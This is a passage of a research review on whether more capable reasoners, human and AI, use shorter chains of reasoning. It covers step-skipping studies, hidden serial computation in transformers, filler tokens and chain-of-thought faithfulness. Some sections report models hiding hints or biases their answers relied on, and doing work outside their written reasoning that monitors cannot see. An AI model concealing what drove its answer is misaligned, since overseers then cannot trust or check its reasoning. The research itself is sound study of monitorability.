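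Blessing and Dronek (2006), in *The Effect of Einstellung on Compositional Processes*, sought a way to detect covert skipping without relying on what people say. They gave 26 undergraduates 96 Symbol Fun problems. Half of the students had to leave out the intermediate line from the start, and the other half only after 48 problems. At four points, every student also judged whether one line followed logically from another. The lines were one step apart in half of these pairs and two steps apart in the rest. A student who has merged the two steps should need little extra time for the two-step pairs.

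The students who started skipping late did not seem to merge the steps. Their disadvantage on the two-step pairs grew over the experiment and was barely statistically significant by the end. Blessing and Dronek conclude that these students never skipped steps mentally. By the time they had to leave out the line, they were so good at the separate steps that merging them may not have been worth the effort. If so, practice on small steps can make a person faster without shortening their reasoning, even when the written solution gets shorter.

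### What geometry experts leave out

Some of the steps experts skip don't look like small steps merged into larger ones. In *Perceptual Chunks in Geometry Problem Solving*, Koedinger and Anderson (1989) recorded five skilled people thinking aloud as they worked out proofs: two graduate students in mathematics, two psychologists with long experience of geometry, and a high-school teacher. Four solved one problem and the fifth solved eight.

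In one problem, a line runs from corner B of a triangle ABC to a point D on side AC. The line meets AC at a right angle and cuts the angle at B in half, and the task is to prove that D is the midpoint of AC. A full proof takes seven steps. One solver had a plan within 13 seconds and mentioned only two inferences, that the line is perpendicular on both sides and that the two smaller triangles are congruent (the same shape and size). He said he was done before he had looked at what he was supposed to prove. Once he knew the triangles were congruent, he could prove that any matching sides or angles were equal.

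Koedinger and Anderson think that skilled solvers recognise familiar figures in a diagram and remember a cluster of facts about each one. One such figure is a pair of congruent triangles with a shared side. Solvers remember five facts about its equal sides and angles, and six pairs of these facts are each enough to prove the rest. A solver who knows one of those pairs can therefore infer the other three facts in one step.

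Planning in this way makes the expert's reasoning more direct as well as shorter, because it leads to fewer dead ends. For one of the harder problems, the shortest proof has seven steps if the solver applies one textbook rule at a time. Koedinger and Anderson estimate that a program trying every rule would go through more than a million positions before finding it. If the solver plans with familiar figures instead, the shortest plan has three steps, and the program would go through at most eight positions.

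Koedinger and Anderson doubt that experts build these shortcuts by merging textbook steps. If any two steps that often occur together could merge, experts should skip steps in no particular pattern. But the researchers' computer model, which plans with geometric figures, matched the solvers on whether to mention or skip a step for 80 of 97 steps. The solvers also couldn't always fill in the missing steps immediately, which would be odd if they had built the shortcuts from those steps and still needed them to write out proofs.

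The evidence is suggestive but thin. Koedinger and Anderson based the model on what skilled solvers said, so its agreement with skilled solvers is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about new people would be. They also recorded no beginners, so the study shows how experts plan but not how they came to plan that way. If they are right, practice can change how a person sees a problem, which is closer to finding a better line of reasoning than to taking larger steps along the old one.

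### Experts and novices in physics

Koedinger and Anderson's longer account, *Abstract planning and perceptual chunks* (1990), uses the same figures to explain why experts can solve fairly simple problems by reasoning forward from the given facts. About a decade earlier, studies of physics problem solving had found that experts tend to work forward, while novices work backward from the unknown quantity.

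For example, suppose a car starts from rest and speeds up by 2 metres per second every second, and we want to know how far it travels in 5 seconds. A novice might reason that distance is average speed times time, so she needs the average speed. That is half the final speed, so she needs the final speed, and only then does she start calculating. An expert sees at once that the final speed is 10 metres per second, so the average is 5 and the distance is 25 metres. Both do the same three calculations, but the expert's reasoning is shorter because he doesn't have to set up goals first.

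Larkin, McDermott and colleagues (1980), in *Models of competence in solving physics problems*, built two computer models, one of a more competent solver and one of a less competent one. The models differ in how they choose the next physics principle and in how automatically they apply it. They accounted well for the order in which people applied principles to problems about motion and forces. The same group's comparison of experts and novices, also published in 1980, describes the expert's large memory for patterns as an index to both facts and possible actions, according to a summary on the website CogSci Summaries.

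The human comparisons behind this work were small. Simon and Simon (1978) compared one expert with one novice on textbook problems. The expert was about four times as fast and used fewer equations. With only two people, the difference could have come from many things besides practice, although later studies also found that experts were faster.

Novices may also reason at length because they lack knowledge. *Expertise in Problem Solving*, a report on several studies of how people solve physics problems, found that novices respond to a problem's surface features and experts to its underlying structure. The novices sometimes lacked the knowledge to make an inference that the solution required. A student like this may write a lot without making progress, and dividing the problem into smaller steps won't help.

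### From counting to remembering

Remembering an answer shortens reasoning more than merging steps can, because it removes the calculation. Researchers have studied this shift from calculating to remembering most closely in simple addition.

A child can work out 3 + 5 in several ways. Stokes, Lai and colleagues describe the most laborious, in which the child counts three fingers on one hand, five on the other, and then all eight, for a total of 16 counts. Counting up from 3 takes 5 counts, and counting up from 5 ("six, seven, eight") takes 3. A child who remembers the answer doesn't need to count.

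Groen and Parkman (1972) timed children's answers to find out which method they use to add. If each count takes the same time, the response time should grow with the number of counts. A child who starts from the larger number and counts up by the smaller should take equally long on 5 + 3 and 3 + 5, and longer on both than on 7 + 2. This pattern fitted first-graders' times best. Their times grew by about 0.4 seconds for each unit of the smaller number, although doubles such as 4 + 4 were fast whatever their size.

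Adults' times also grew with the smaller number, but only by about 0.02 seconds per unit. Groen and Parkman thought this was too fast for counting, because even silent counting takes much longer per number. They suggested that adults nearly always remember the answer and occasionally count instead. If an adult counts on 5% of sums, at a child's speed of 0.4 seconds per count, the average increase is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 seconds per unit.

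Siegler (1987) showed that such averages can be misleading. He asked young children after each sum how they had solved it, and they reported counting up from the larger number only 36% of the time. On the other sums, they said they had guessed, remembered the answer, counted from one or broken the problem into easier parts. Yet their response times, taken together, fitted Groen and Parkman's account, in which children add by counting up from the larger number.

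In Siegler's account, children shift from counting to remembering gradually, one sum at a time. Whenever a child works out an answer, the link in memory between that sum and that answer gets a little stronger. Once the link is strong enough, the child states the answer without counting. A child may therefore answer 2 + 2 from memory for years while still counting out 8 + 5.

### Do adults still count?

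Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) questioned whether adults answer even the smallest sums from memory. They timed about ninety adults on sums of the numbers 1 to 4 and found that response times rose steadily with the size of both numbers. They argued that there would be no reason for such a regular increase if the answers came straight from memory. They suggested that adults instead count very quickly along the sequence of numbers without noticing it.

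If adults still add by counting, practice has sped up the child's method without shortening it. By Groen and Parkman's figures, an adult would count about twenty times as fast as a first-grader but make just as many counts. The adult would sincerely report remembering the answer, because the counting would be too fast to notice. An adult who writes "3 + 2 = 5" has written one step, whether they counted or remembered.

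Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016) then tested adults on all the sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9 and narrowed the claim. They concluded that adults count only when the two numbers are different and both are 4 or less. On this view, people remember the answers to larger sums such as 8 + 5, where counting would take too long.

Chen and Campbell (2018) reanalysed the published data and rejected this conclusion. They found that several of the small sums didn't fit the counting account and that nothing in the response times changed at 4. An older theory of memory, in which similar sums interfere with one another, predicted the times for the same sums very well. They concluded that the evidence doesn't justify giving up the view that adults remember these answers.

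The theory that adults remember the answers still seems somewhat stronger, since it explains small and large sums in the same way. But both theories predict that larger sums take longer, so response times alone are unlikely to show which is right. After half a century of research, we still don't know how many steps an adult takes to add 3 and 2, so it is risky to infer a short line of reasoning from a quick answer to a harder problem.

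### Training models to skip steps

Researchers can give a language model a kind of practice that is much easier to observe. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?* (2024), Liu, Guo and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion), on three tasks: a version of Blessing and Anderson's artificial algebra, adding numbers of up to three digits, and working out which way someone is facing after a series of turns.

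The researchers first trained models on complete solutions, each with an instruction such as "Solve it in 4 steps". They then asked the models for solutions one or two steps shorter. They kept the short solutions that reached the right answer, added them to the complete ones and trained a model on the mixture. After five rounds of this, they trained a fresh model on the final mixture without length instructions, to see how many steps it would use.

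At first, when Llama 2 had to solve the algebra problems in one step fewer than usual, it got only 8% right, and with two fewer it got 3%. By the end, more than 90% of its shortened solutions were right. On the other two tasks, the models hardly skipped any steps when asked, so Liu and colleagues started them off with some shortened solutions made by simple rules. In the task about turns, for example, they left out a right turn followed immediately by a left turn, because the two cancel.

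The table compares models trained only on complete solutions with models trained on the final mixture. The hardest problems, such as sums with up to seven digits in each number, were much longer than any in training.

| Model and task | Steps on familiar problems | Accuracy on hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, algebra | 3.19, then 2.43 | 7.9%, then 8.1% |
| Llama 2, addition | 2.86, then 1.46 | 0.0%, then 4.8% |
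| Llama 2, turns | 7.01, then 6.45 | 42.0%, then 51.8% |
| Phi-3-mini, algebra | 3.19, then 2.75 | 4.1%, then 11.1% |
| Phi-3-mini, addition | 2.86, then 2.08 | 5.4%, then 15.0% |
| Phi-3-mini, turns | 7.01, then 6.12 | 62.7%, then 73.9% |

On familiar problems, every model in the table was more than 99% accurate, so the final models lost almost no accuracy by skipping steps. They also merged steps much as people seem to. For example, a model might add 90 and 64 in a single step instead of adding one column of digits at a time. Llama 2 got better at these larger steps over the rounds.

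The gains on harder problems are less clear. Results varied a lot between runs, and Llama 2's accuracy on the longest lists of turns fell to 29% after the first round, then recovered. The final models still got most of the hardest algebra and addition problems wrong. When Llama 2 improved on the longest lists of turns, it used about as many steps as before (19.5, compared with 19.4), so shorter reasoning can't have caused the improvement.

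One possible reason is that the models were trained on several different solutions to each problem. Liu and colleagues ruled out the simplest alternative, that the later models had more training. When they trained Llama 2 on only complete solutions for about as long, it got between 2% and 5% of the hardest algebra problems right, compared with 14% when they trained it on the mixture. But they didn't test a mixture of different solutions that were all the same length. Phi-3-mini also did worse on these problems when trained only on shortened solutions, getting 7.9% right instead of 11.1%, so it apparently needed the complete steps as well as the shortcuts.

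A short solution could indicate either failure or skill, depending on the stage of training. Before models practiced skipping steps, they often left steps out on problems longer than those they had trained on, and got the answers wrong. After several rounds of practice, they still left steps out but got more answers right.

The method gave no benefit on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Over five rounds, the average solution to the easier problems fell from 4.23 steps to 4.08, and accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.4%. The shortened solutions often contained mistakes in the middle. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of these problems need the whole chain of reasoning, and note that Yu and colleagues (2024) also found it hard to train a model to solve problems without a chain of thought.

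Later work has had more success shortening reasoning that was longer to begin with. Chen and colleagues, for example, roughly halved QwQ-32B-Preview's output on competition problems with no loss of accuracy. But most of that reduction could have come from deleting repeated solutions. Liu and colleagues' models had little to delete, because they were already solving word problems in about four steps. Removing repetition seems to be much easier than teaching a model to take larger steps.

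### Practice and general ability

These studies show that practice can shorten reasoning on the problems a person or model has practised. Comparing experts with novices can't test whether more intelligent people also reason more briefly about new problems, because the experts have had years more practice. The geometry teacher may be no quicker than anyone else at planning a proof in a subject that is new to her.

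Liu and colleagues tested whether skipping carries over to a new task. They trained Phi-3-mini on all three tasks but gave it shortened solutions for only two, leaving out a different task each time. On algebra and the turns task, the model used about as many steps as one that had never seen a shortened solution (2.71 compared with 2.65 for algebra, and 6.98 compared with 7.01 for turns). On addition, the number of steps fell noticeably, from 2.86 to 2.59, but accuracy on familiar sums also fell, from 100% to 95.7%. Liu and colleagues emphasise that accuracy on harder problems mostly improved, and conclude that the ability to skip steps can generalise. But the step counts suggest that the model largely skipped steps only on the tasks where it had learned to do so.

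Vadim Krutetskii, a Soviet psychologist who studied mathematically gifted schoolchildren in the 1950s and 1960s, made the observation that comes closest to linking brevity with ability. He reported that able pupils began to abbreviate their reasoning after a few problems of a new type, and sometimes on the first one. Average pupils needed much more practice, and weak pupils had trouble abbreviating at all. Practice on that type of problem can't explain these differences if all the pupils had the same amount of it.

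But a problem that is new to a pupil usually has some familiar parts. Blessing found that one of the best predictors of success at Symbol Fun was whether people could draw on what they knew about algebra. Krutetskii's able pupils probably knew more mathematics than the others to begin with, and may have recognised parts of the new problems. He also selected them for being good at mathematics, so his results are weak evidence about people who are intelligent in general. A better test would be to measure pupils' ability in advance, teach them all an artificial task like Symbol Fun, and use pairs of lines like Blessing and Dronek's to see who merges steps first.

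## Computation that does not appear in the written steps

Adults may add 3 and 2 by counting so fast that they don't notice, and a language model can also do work that does not appear in its text. The model makes one pass through its network to write each token, which is a word or part of a word, and each pass takes billions of multiplications and additions. A larger network does more of these operations in each pass, and a deeper one does more of them in sequence. A chain of thought may therefore be shorter because its steps are larger, even though the reasoning is no simpler.

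### How much computation a short chain takes

The computation needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses for it. This allows a rough estimate of total computation for two of the earlier comparisons, though neither study reports one. Wu and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen2.5 model did best with 14 steps and the largest with 4. For these two models, the first row of the table multiplies parameters, in billions, by steps, assuming that both models' steps have equal numbers of tokens. For the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models in the benchmark of Du and colleagues, the second row multiplies the parameters used for each token, in billions, by the average response length, in thousands of tokens. The rows use different units, so values are comparable only within a row.

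| Models | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, at its best length | 1.5 × 14 = 21 | 72 × 4 = 288 |
| Qwen3.5, average response | 9 × 116.2 ≈ 1,046 | 17 × 26.2 ≈ 445 |

The larger Qwen2.5 model wrote less than a third as many steps as the smaller one but did about 14 times as much computation. For the two totals to match, its steps would have to be about one-fourteenth as long as the smaller model's, which is unlikely.

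In the Qwen3.5 comparison, the larger model did less than half as much computation as the smaller one. Du and colleagues call the extra computation of wordy small models an "Overthinking Tax". But the smaller model's total includes its many wrong answers. If the two models used equal numbers of tokens on the problems they solved, which is possible given the published averages, the larger one did almost twice as much computation to produce each correct answer.

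A stronger model that writes less may do either more or less total computation than a weaker one, depending on how much larger it is and how much less it writes.

### How much sequential work fits into one pass

A network can do a huge number of operations at the same time, but only a limited number one after another before it writes the next token. Its total computation therefore doesn't measure how many it can do in sequence. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions. One person has to do them one after another, but four people can do them in three rounds. Each person first adds one pair of numbers, then two of them add the resulting sums in pairs, and one does the last addition.

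*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit by breaking a network into operations on at most two numbers and looking for the longest sequence of operations between one readable output, such as a token, and the next. Adding four numbers counts as two operations in sequence, and adding eight counts as three, because separate pairs can be added at the same time.

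For Google's Gemma 3 models, the calculated upper bound on rounds of computation in one pass is 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter one. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Each round is a tiny operation inside the network, so a model can't fit anything like 11,662 steps of reasoning into one pass. The true numbers may be lower, because there may be a way to do the same computation in fewer rounds.

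Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different count and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the number of values representing each token, S is the text length in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 48 layers, d = 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 48 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 3,936. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, but doubling d raises it by only 5%. A wider model can therefore do much more computation in parallel but hardly any more in sequence.

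A stronger model can shorten its written reasoning only so far, because within a single pass, a result from a late layer can't go back to an earlier one. Once the model has written the result down, the next pass can start from it at the first layer. Some problems, such as adding many numbers, split into parts that a network can handle in parallel. For others, including some planning problems, computer scientists widely believe that no such shortcut exists, so a model would have to write out intermediate results to solve large cases.

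Sheffield and colleagues report that depth in open models has grown slowly. By their count, no open model that writes out its reasoning has a depth above about 17,000. Developers have instead added sequential computation mostly by having models write more. Training a model to do several written steps in one pass makes better use of the rounds of computation it already has, but doesn't increase its depth.

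### Do deeper models use their extra layers?

A deeper model can compute more sequential steps, but it may not use its extra layers to do so. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten school word problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later computation changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on later tokens. Those layers seem mainly to refine the choice of the current token, not to produce intermediate results for later use.

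If a model solved harder problems by performing more operations in sequence, it should rely more on later layers for those problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this in competition mathematics of increasing difficulty or in questions that require chaining several facts. They also compared a shallow Qwen model with a deeper one and found that layers at the same relative position matched best. The deeper model appeared to spread the same kind of computation over more layers, making smaller changes in each.

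The 14-fold difference in the Qwen2.5 estimate may therefore greatly overstate the difference in useful reasoning. Yet among Wu and colleagues' small addition models, those with more layers did best with fewer steps. This may be because training on steps of many sizes taught the models to use their layers in a way that general-purpose models don't.

### Answers without written reasoning

One way to test what a model can do without written steps is to make it answer immediately. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) did this in *Reading Between the Dots* with two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their tasks is to solve a short system of equations, such as finding 3da − 79 when ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, where ab and da are variable names. The solver has to compute 102, 81 and 243 before reaching the answer, 164. DeepSeek V3 answered 31% of these problems correctly without writing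 any of the intermediate values.

The researchers looked for those values inside the model using the logit lens, which translates a network's internal state at a given layer into the token it most resembles. The earlier values appeared in earlier layers and the answer in later ones, all within a single pass. This is some evidence that a large model can do several dependent operations between tokens. Csordás and colleagues did not find this in Llama, but the two studies used different models and problems, so both results could be right.

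Brauer and colleagues then inserted filler between the question and the answer: rows of dots, numbers in counting order or letters of the alphabet. Filler contains no information about the problem, but each extra token gives the model another pass. The table shows accuracy without filler and the improved accuracy with it.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two facts, such as two atomic numbers | 21%, then 24% | 27%, then 36% |
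| Finding a letter in a name the model must first recall | 61%, then 70% | 69%, then 75% |
| Solving a system of equations | 31%, then 61% | 18%, then 36% |

On an easier addition task, such as adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died, DeepSeek V3 improved from 54% to about 72% with filler. Dots, numbers and letters helped about equally, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense if the model uses the extra passes to work on the question. Very long filler lowered accuracy again. The effect isn't universal among large models, since Qwen3 480B gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

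The internal states at the filler positions contained parts of the solution. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first fact appeared near the start of the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts were often there but the sum was missing.

To check that the model used these filler states, the researchers replaced them with the states from a different system of equations. This changed the answer in about 35% of cases, and in about 6% the model gave the other problem's answer. The filler states therefore affect the answer, though the swap usually damaged the calculation instead of replacing one value with another.

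Filler tokens, such as dots, seem to work differently from written reasoning. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its reasoning, each intermediate value appeared inside the model just before it wrote that value. With filler, the values appeared in the same order through the layers as in a single pass, but were spread over many token positions. The extra tokens probably let the model do more computation in parallel but not more sequential steps, because a dot doesn't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer.

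Older models did not benefit from filler. Lanham, Chen and colleagues replaced the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model with dots and found that it did no better than when it answered immediately (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023). According to Brauer and colleagues, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with special training on suitable tasks. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had no such training for these tasks.

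Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, also improved when given filler, from 31% to 46% on the equations with its written reasoning suppressed. When asked to produce the filler itself, it did so in 71% of attempts, and its performance improved in those attempts too. This suggests that newer models can do more computation without writing it down, but a handful of models is too few to show that this ability grows steadily with capability.

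### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A model may write out steps that it doesn't need. Lanham and colleagues tested for this by asking models the same questions with and without a chain of thought. The models ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. The researchers took an unchanged answer as a sign that it didn't depend on the written reasoning. On seven of eight multiple-choice tests, the 175-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often than the 13-billion-parameter one.

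They also gave the models sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each with two or three digits. Larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without written steps, and models of any given size were more likely to do so on easier sums. The largest model's written steps could be large. In one solution, it added eight numbers in four pairs, giving 181 + 140 + 79 + 92, and then wrote the total, 492, without further working.

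Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning, meaning text that is less likely to reflect how the model reached its answer. But a model's answers can also stay the same with or without written reasoning because it is good at the task. A model that gets 95% of sums right both ways must give the same answer to at least 90% of them. One that improves from 20% to 50% when it writes out its reasoning can give the same answer to at most 70%. More accurate models will therefore tend to look less dependent on their written reasoning, even if they use it on every problem they can't solve without it.

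Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the test on three other model families and found similar trends in some of them. Part of the pattern came from weak models that favoured a particular letter in multiple-choice questions and so gave the same answer with or without written steps. After correcting for this bias, Bentham and colleagues found the score was closely related to accuracy (R² = 0.74), and they doubted that it measures faithfulness.

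Even so, if larger models can solve more sums without writing anything, they can probably also do more between written steps, as Wu and colleagues' account requires. But the results don't show that larger models ignore their written reasoning on problems they can't solve without it. On the multiple-choice tests, the 175-billion-parameter model's answers depended most on written reasoning for algebra word problems, where it raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, and least for easy science questions, where accuracy was 96% with or without it.

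Later studies look more directly at whether the written reasoning is faithful to how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that reasoning models are generally more faithful than ordinary ones, but still sometimes hide a bias or use an illogical shortcut. *Lie to Me* (2026) examines whether reasoning models acknowledge hints about the answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

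In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) analysed reasoning that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful, and found that 69% of the unfaithful cases had wrong answers. Unfaithful reasoning is therefore not mainly good solvers leaving out steps they don't need. The share may be somewhat inflated, since people may notice bad reasoning more easily when the answer is wrong.

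### How direct the hidden path is

Researchers can also study how a model's internal state changes as it writes. Each state is a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space, so a response traces a path through that space. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) defines the directness of this path as the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the distance travelled. A straight path scores 1, and one that returns to its starting point scores 0.

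Longer paths score lower on directness even if nothing else about them changes. For example, a random walk of 100 equal steps typically ends about 10 steps from its start, so its directness is about 0.1. A walk of 400 steps typically ends about 20 steps away, so its directness is about 0.05. Because models write more on hard problems, their paths on those problems will look less direct simply because they are longer.

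Gjølbye and colleagues therefore estimated how directness changes with length for each model, and subtracted the value expected for each response's length. They then tested whether this corrected directness rose or fell with the difficulty of the problem. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families on 500 problems each in programming, mathematics and logic. The table shows the median correlation between difficulty and corrected directness.

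| Problems | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logic | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Correcting for length reversed the result for reasoning models on programming problems, where the median had been −0.73. After the correction, their paths on harder programming problems were more direct than expected for their length, while ordinary models showed almost no such pattern. The difference between the two kinds of model was small in mathematics and almost absent in logic. In programming, it held among correct answers alone and among wrong answers alone, but its size depended on how the researchers corrected for length.

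These correlations compare easy and hard problems within each model, so they don't show that stronger models have more direct paths overall. A direct hidden path also isn't the same as direct reasoning. In four of the six reasoning models, the pattern in programming was associated with more changes of strategy and more expressions of uncertainty, both of which usually make the written reasoning less direct. The researchers warn that their measure doesn't directly capture reasoning quality.

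Successful reasoning doesn't necessarily involve less change in a model's hidden states. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026), a reasoning model's hidden states tended to change more from token to token in correct attempts than in incorrect ones, especially near the end. An ordinary model showed little difference.

### What a short chain can leave out

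A short chain of thought may omit the reasons that decided the answer. The model may have worked them out between two written steps, or reached the answer before writing anything. This is less likely on hard problems that need a long sequence of dependent operations, because current models have to write out some of that work. But even then, a model may leave out a short consideration that matters, such as a hint it relied on.

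Researchers can recover some of this unwritten computation from the model's internal states. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens and a second language model to recover 82–94% of the hidden intermediate values on four kinds of task. These tasks had clear intermediate values to look for, so unwritten reasoning about an open-ended question would probably be much harder to recover.

New designs could also reduce how much a model has to write. Some experimental models feed their internal states back into the network instead of turning them into words. Sheffield and colleagues say that a model taking 100 of these unwritten steps can do about 100 times as much hidden work in sequence. They also note that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. The cause is unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the model's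 depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

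## How training lengthens and shortens reasoning

A model's reasoning can get shorter because the model has become more capable or because its training rewarded brevity. Comparing finished models rarely shows which, since developers seldom disclose how they treated length in training. Following one model through its training is more informative.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero seems to be a counterexample to the claim that stronger reasoners are briefer. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 after training it by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions. Its accuracy and reasoning length rose together during training. The weaker and stronger versions were the same network at different stages, so neither size nor architecture can explain the difference. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) describes such growth in reasoning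 length as a general tendency of reinforcement learning.

This is direct evidence against the idea that a stronger reasoner takes a shorter path on the same problem. It is less informative about optimal length. The model may have started out writing too little, in which case training moved it towards its optimal length. Training may also have raised the optimal length by teaching the model to check its work and abandon approaches that fail. Lee and colleagues found that R1 often does best with about three times as many tokens as V3, which fits the second explanation.

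### Two runs in which length fell

Wu and colleagues report the opposite trend. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LeetCode-2K, a set of programming problems, and rewarded only the outcome. As accuracy rose, the average answer got shorter.

This is a single run with one model. Its answers averaged only a few hundred tokens (if tokens are the unit in the plot), so they contained little of the long checking and backtracking that reasoning models do. The researchers also used LeetCode-2K for both training and evaluation, and trained for up to ten passes through the data. If they evaluated the model on problems it had trained on, it may have memorized parts of the solutions, and its answers would then have become shorter through practice on those problems.

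Their other run used the small GPT-2 model whose accuracy on sums of 24 additions fell from 96% with 5 steps to 68% with 24 steps. Within 40 rounds of reinforcement learning, the model came to favour 5 steps. Because 5 steps was the most accurate and the shortest of its five lengths, we can't tell from this run whether training moves a model towards its best length or just towards short answers.

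### Why reward favours the best length

Wu and colleagues also give a proof that reinforcement learning leads a model to its optimal length. They treat each length as an option with a fixed success rate, like a row of slot machines that pay out at different rates. The model gives option i a score θᵢ and picks it with probability

πᵢ = e^(θᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(θⱼ)

If Aᵢ is the success rate of option i, the model's average success rate is J = Σᵢ πᵢAᵢ. Training adjusts the scores to raise J, and the slope for each score is

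∂J/∂θᵢ = πᵢ(Aᵢ − J)

An option's score therefore rises if its success rate is above the current average and falls if it is below. As bad options become rarer, the average goes up and options that were once above it drop below, until only the best one is left.

The GPT-2 run can illustrate this. If all five lengths are equally common at first, the average success rate is 88.4%, so every length except 24 steps becomes more common, even the 12-step solutions, which are right 89% of the time. Once the 24-step solutions have disappeared, the average of the other four is 93.5%, and the 12-step solutions start to become less common. Accuracy eventually reaches 96% because the model has learned which length to use, not because it has become better at adding.

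The proof contains a small error, but its conclusion still holds. It treats πᵢ(Aᵢ − J) as the rate at which each option's probability grows, but under ordinary gradient ascent this is the rate at which the option's score grows. The scores of common options change faster, so the best option can become less likely for a while. Suppose a model uses three reasoning lengths. The best is right 90% of the time but used in only 1% of attempts, the second is right 80% of the time and used in 79%, and the third is right 40% of the time and used in 20%. The best length becomes even rarer at first because the second gains so quickly. The best would eventually become the most common, but real training works from a limited sample of attempts and may stop long before then.

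The proof does not show that the best length is short. Training should move a model toward its optimal length, so the model should write more if it starts below that length and less if it starts above it. R1-Zero's lengthening answers and the shrinking answers on LeetCode are both compatible with this, so neither tests the proof unless someone first measures accuracy at each length. The proof's main limitation here is that it holds the success rates fixed, while training can change them. The optimal length can rise if a model gets better at long chains, and fall if it learns to take larger steps.

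### Penalties on length

An ordinary reward is the same for a correct answer of 50 tokens as for one of 2,000, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out. Many developers and researchers therefore add a penalty. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give a wrong answer nothing and a correct one

reward = 1 − α × σ((length − mean) / SD)

The mean and standard deviation (SD) are calculated from the lengths of the model's own correct answers to the same question. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.90, one that is 1 SD shorter earns about 0.95, and one that is 1 SD longer earns about 0.85. Because α is always below 1, even a very long correct answer earns more than a wrong one. Comparing answers to the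 same question avoids penalizing the model for writing more on hard problems.

They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B this way for only 100 steps. The model then used about 50% fewer tokens on GSM8K's school word problems, with similar accuracy. On the MATH competition problems it used 30% fewer and lost about 1% in accuracy, and on AIME 2024 it used 16% fewer and gained slightly in accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed, so greater capability can't explain the shorter answers. The model learned to write less, especially on the easiest problems.

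Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, report shortening answers by over 70% with the simplest length penalty, which cuts off any answer that reaches a limit. They attribute earlier methods' loss of accuracy to poor optimisation rather than to the penalty itself.

Many training runs without an explicit length penalty still limit response length. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), reinforcement learning shortened responses even when the reward depended only on accuracy and format. But all the runs capped responses at 4,096 tokens, and a response that reaches the cap before giving an answer gets no accuracy reward. The cap therefore penalizes models that tend to write long responses.

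The training method can also favour a particular length. The original form of GRPO, the method used to train R1-Zero, divides the training signal for each answer by the answer's length. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is therefore penalised only a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 1,000. Correct answers are rewarded more per token when they are short. As a result, a model that is usually wrong may drift towards longer answers, and one that is usually right towards shorter ones, even if length has no effect on accuracy. This could have contributed to the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers, but it is unlikely to explain why they also became more accurate.

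### Longer than the best length

Reinforcement learning without a length penalty can leave a model's reasoning much longer than is best for accuracy. Nohara and colleagues trained copies of three small models with length penalties of different strengths. Accuracy often rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, copies of Qwen3-4B-Base trained without a penalty got 19.5% right with more than 12,000 tokens, while the best penalised copy got 24.7% right with about 6,600.

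If training always led to the best length, the unpenalised copy should have learned to reason more briefly. It may have needed more than its 320 training steps, or its best length may have been greater on the training problems than on AIME. Chance could also explain part of the gap, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and the comparison uses the best of several penalised copies. For Qwen3-1.7B, the unpenalised copy did as well as the best penalised one or slightly better.

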